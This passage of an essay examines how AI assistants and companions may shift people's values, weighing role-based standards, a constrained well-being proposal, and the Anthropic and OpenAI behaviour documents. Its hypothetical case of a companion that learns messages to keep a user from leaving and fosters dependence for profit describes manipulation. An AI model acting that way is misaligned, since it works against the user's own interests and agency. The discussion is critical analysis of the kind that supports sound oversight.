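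Comparing people with their own past would recover all three points in this example, but only because nothing else changed. In a real decade there would also be elections, new laws and a different mix of generations. Once everyone uses AI, it even becomes unclear what it means to ask what Maya would have valued without it. We would have to imagine her without the tutor and also with different lessons, different friends and parents who had read different things, and with enough of these changes the answer would no longer be a prediction about Maya.

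If a company compares each new assistant only with the previous one, small changes can add up without ever failing the test. If the limit is half a point per release and each release moves users by 0.3 points, ten releases move them by three points and all ten pass.

Some comparisons would still be useful. Randomised experiments by AI companies, as suggested earlier, could show which version of an assistant changes people's values more, though not how much both versions have changed them. Researchers could also record people's values now, while some people still use little or no AI. Those records couldn't show what would have happened without AI, but they would at least keep later generations from treating their own values as the baseline.

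### Standards for a role

Given these problems, one could avoid choosing among a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. A system with a narrow job would follow criteria for that job, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. There would be many systems with different standards, rather than a single AI serving humanity's combined preferences.

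This helps most where people have long experience of the role. Most people think a mathematics teacher may inspire a love of mathematics but should not use lessons to convert pupils to a religion. A good therapist aims for the client to stop needing therapy. We could apply these standards to Maya's tutor and Tom's chatbot without predicting what Maya or Tom will value in ten years.

Jo's companion has no such role to follow. A friend may tell her that he misses her, but the companion is a product, and its maker may profit from her staying. Someone has to decide whether the companion should behave like a friend, a carer or an entertainer, and each choice would permit different changes in her.

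Even the standards for teachers and therapists depend on a judgment about which changes are good. A teacher may encourage a love of mathematics but not a religious conversion, because people have decided that only the first is part of the job. The proposal moves that judgment from the developer to a wider group, which is an improvement. But AI may influence the group too. People who grew up with companions like Jo's might agree to standards that allow dependence, just as people who are used to assistants that listen might agree to weaker privacy rules.

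### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence people and propose to govern how. Their system would try to maximise its estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to five conditions. One is the pair of caps on influence described earlier. Another requires that the person's layers of preference, from momentary wants to abstract values, do not conflict too much:

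sum over all steps t of γ^t × D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε

D measures how far the layers disagree at step t, given the person's preferences θ_t and situation s_t. γ is at most 1 and can make later conflict count for less, and ε is the most conflict the rule allows. The remaining conditions are that the person should not regret the path when she looks back at the end, that the AI should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate, and that it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

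Jo's case shows why no single condition is enough. While she still cares about her friends, her desire to see them conflicts with her desire to talk to the companion. Once she stops caring about them, that conflict disappears, so the change that looks worst from outside improves her coherence score. She also has no regrets by the end, because the rule judges the change by her final preferences. The condition on keeping options open might protect her friendships, but it matters less as uncertainty about her preferences shrinks, and little may remain after a year of nightly conversations. The caps on influence would probably protect her best, if the developer chose life without the companion as the baseline.

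Kanwal and Tran also distinguish between what an AI learns to do and how designers present it, such as which options appear on the screen. This distinction would help assign responsibility in Jo's case. The message that keeps her from leaving might be one the model learned because it worked, or one a designer wrote. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a program that only converts currencies would need far fewer safeguards than a companion.

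The proposal's conditions still depend on a view of which changes are good, as the paper acknowledges. Comparing an AI's influence with what would happen without it helps limit manipulation, but can favor leaving people on a path that already leads to addiction, discrimination or violence. To justify changing that path, someone must decide that the change would be an improvement. Developers must still make that decision, but the proposal requires them to state it as a baseline, a measure of distance from that baseline, or a limit, so that others can dispute it.

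### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

AI companies already make such decisions in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote one for Anthropic's Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, which they say plays a crucial role in training. They ask Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. For example, if Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix some code, it can voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way. They also ask it to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

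Under these instructions, Claude should respect a user's decisions, which favours their current preferences, and also care about their long-term flourishing, which goes beyond those preferences. The two aims lead to the same response when the user is fixing code, but they can conflict for someone like Jo, who has decided to spend every evening with a chatbot. The constitution mostly relies on Claude's judgment rather than fixed rules, because rules often don't fit situations that nobody foresaw. That is reasonable for such varied cases, but it makes it harder for outsiders to predict which aim Claude will put first. Askell and colleagues also say that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

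OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the new version's five underlying values is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That is close to Ammann's criterion, and it would count against Jo's companion even though Jo is content.

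The revised Spec also explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, and it adds a default of following relevant social norms. Both could cause trouble when values change. Memories can lead a model to keep acting on preferences the user has outgrown. And if AI has weakened a country's norms about privacy, a model that follows current norms will follow the weakened ones.

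In an earlier explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. This matters for AI companions, since a company that earned more from longer conversations would have a reason to encourage dependence. But users' benefit can mean what they want now, what they will later be glad of, or what they would want on reflection, and these differ in the cases that matter most here.

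Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version is similar in philosophy to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example like Tom's, in which the user gets what he asked for and his attitude to his family also changes, would be more instructive.

### Who should judge for a society

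A developer is badly placed to judge whether a whole society's values have changed for the better, because it may profit from the change and its own staff's values will have changed too. OpenAI also argues for restraint because training models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society would mean judging moral questions on a very broad scale. But restraint doesn't make a developer neutral, because an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people can shift their values anyway.

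Users can judge their own lives, but each sees only a small part of a general shift. A legislature can act for everyone, though its members also live with AI. A deliberative poll could include people who use AI heavily and people who avoid it. If both groups accepted the new attitude to privacy after hearing how it came about, that would be better evidence of legitimacy than a high approval rating. The evidence would be stronger still if people in a country with fewer AI assistants reached the same conclusion.

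Berry's work on migrants suggests a question these judges could answer: were people free to choose how they changed? His four strategies assume that migrants are. He compares assimilation to a melting pot when migrants choose it, and to a pressure cooker when the larger society forces it on them. Two groups could end up with the same values by these two routes. Berry adds that migrants can only choose integration if the host society is open to it, because someone can't keep her heritage culture and take part in the wider society if employers and schools shut her out for keeping it.

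For privacy, this means looking at what happens to people who refuse an AI assistant that listens to them. If they can still find work, see a doctor and keep their friends, the majority's new attitude is at least partly chosen. If they can't, the change is closer to forced assimilation, even if no one planned it and every user clicked "agree". Regulators could track this by checking which services are available without an AI assistant and how much more they cost that way.

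The comparison with migrants has limits. Many migrants can identify a dominant group that sets the rules, whereas the pressure to use AI may come from millions of separate decisions. Children born after the change won't have chosen it, but they don't choose any of the norms they inherit. Their freedom depends on whether they can still meet people who live differently and could realistically join them.

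Public institutions therefore have a stronger claim to protect the conditions under which values change than to decide what those values should become. They can require honesty, fund long-term measurement of people's values, and keep it practical for people to refuse the technology. Even this role depends on the view that good change is change people can question and resist. People who think a society should keep its traditions no matter what would reject that view, as would people who are certain they have found the right values for everyone.
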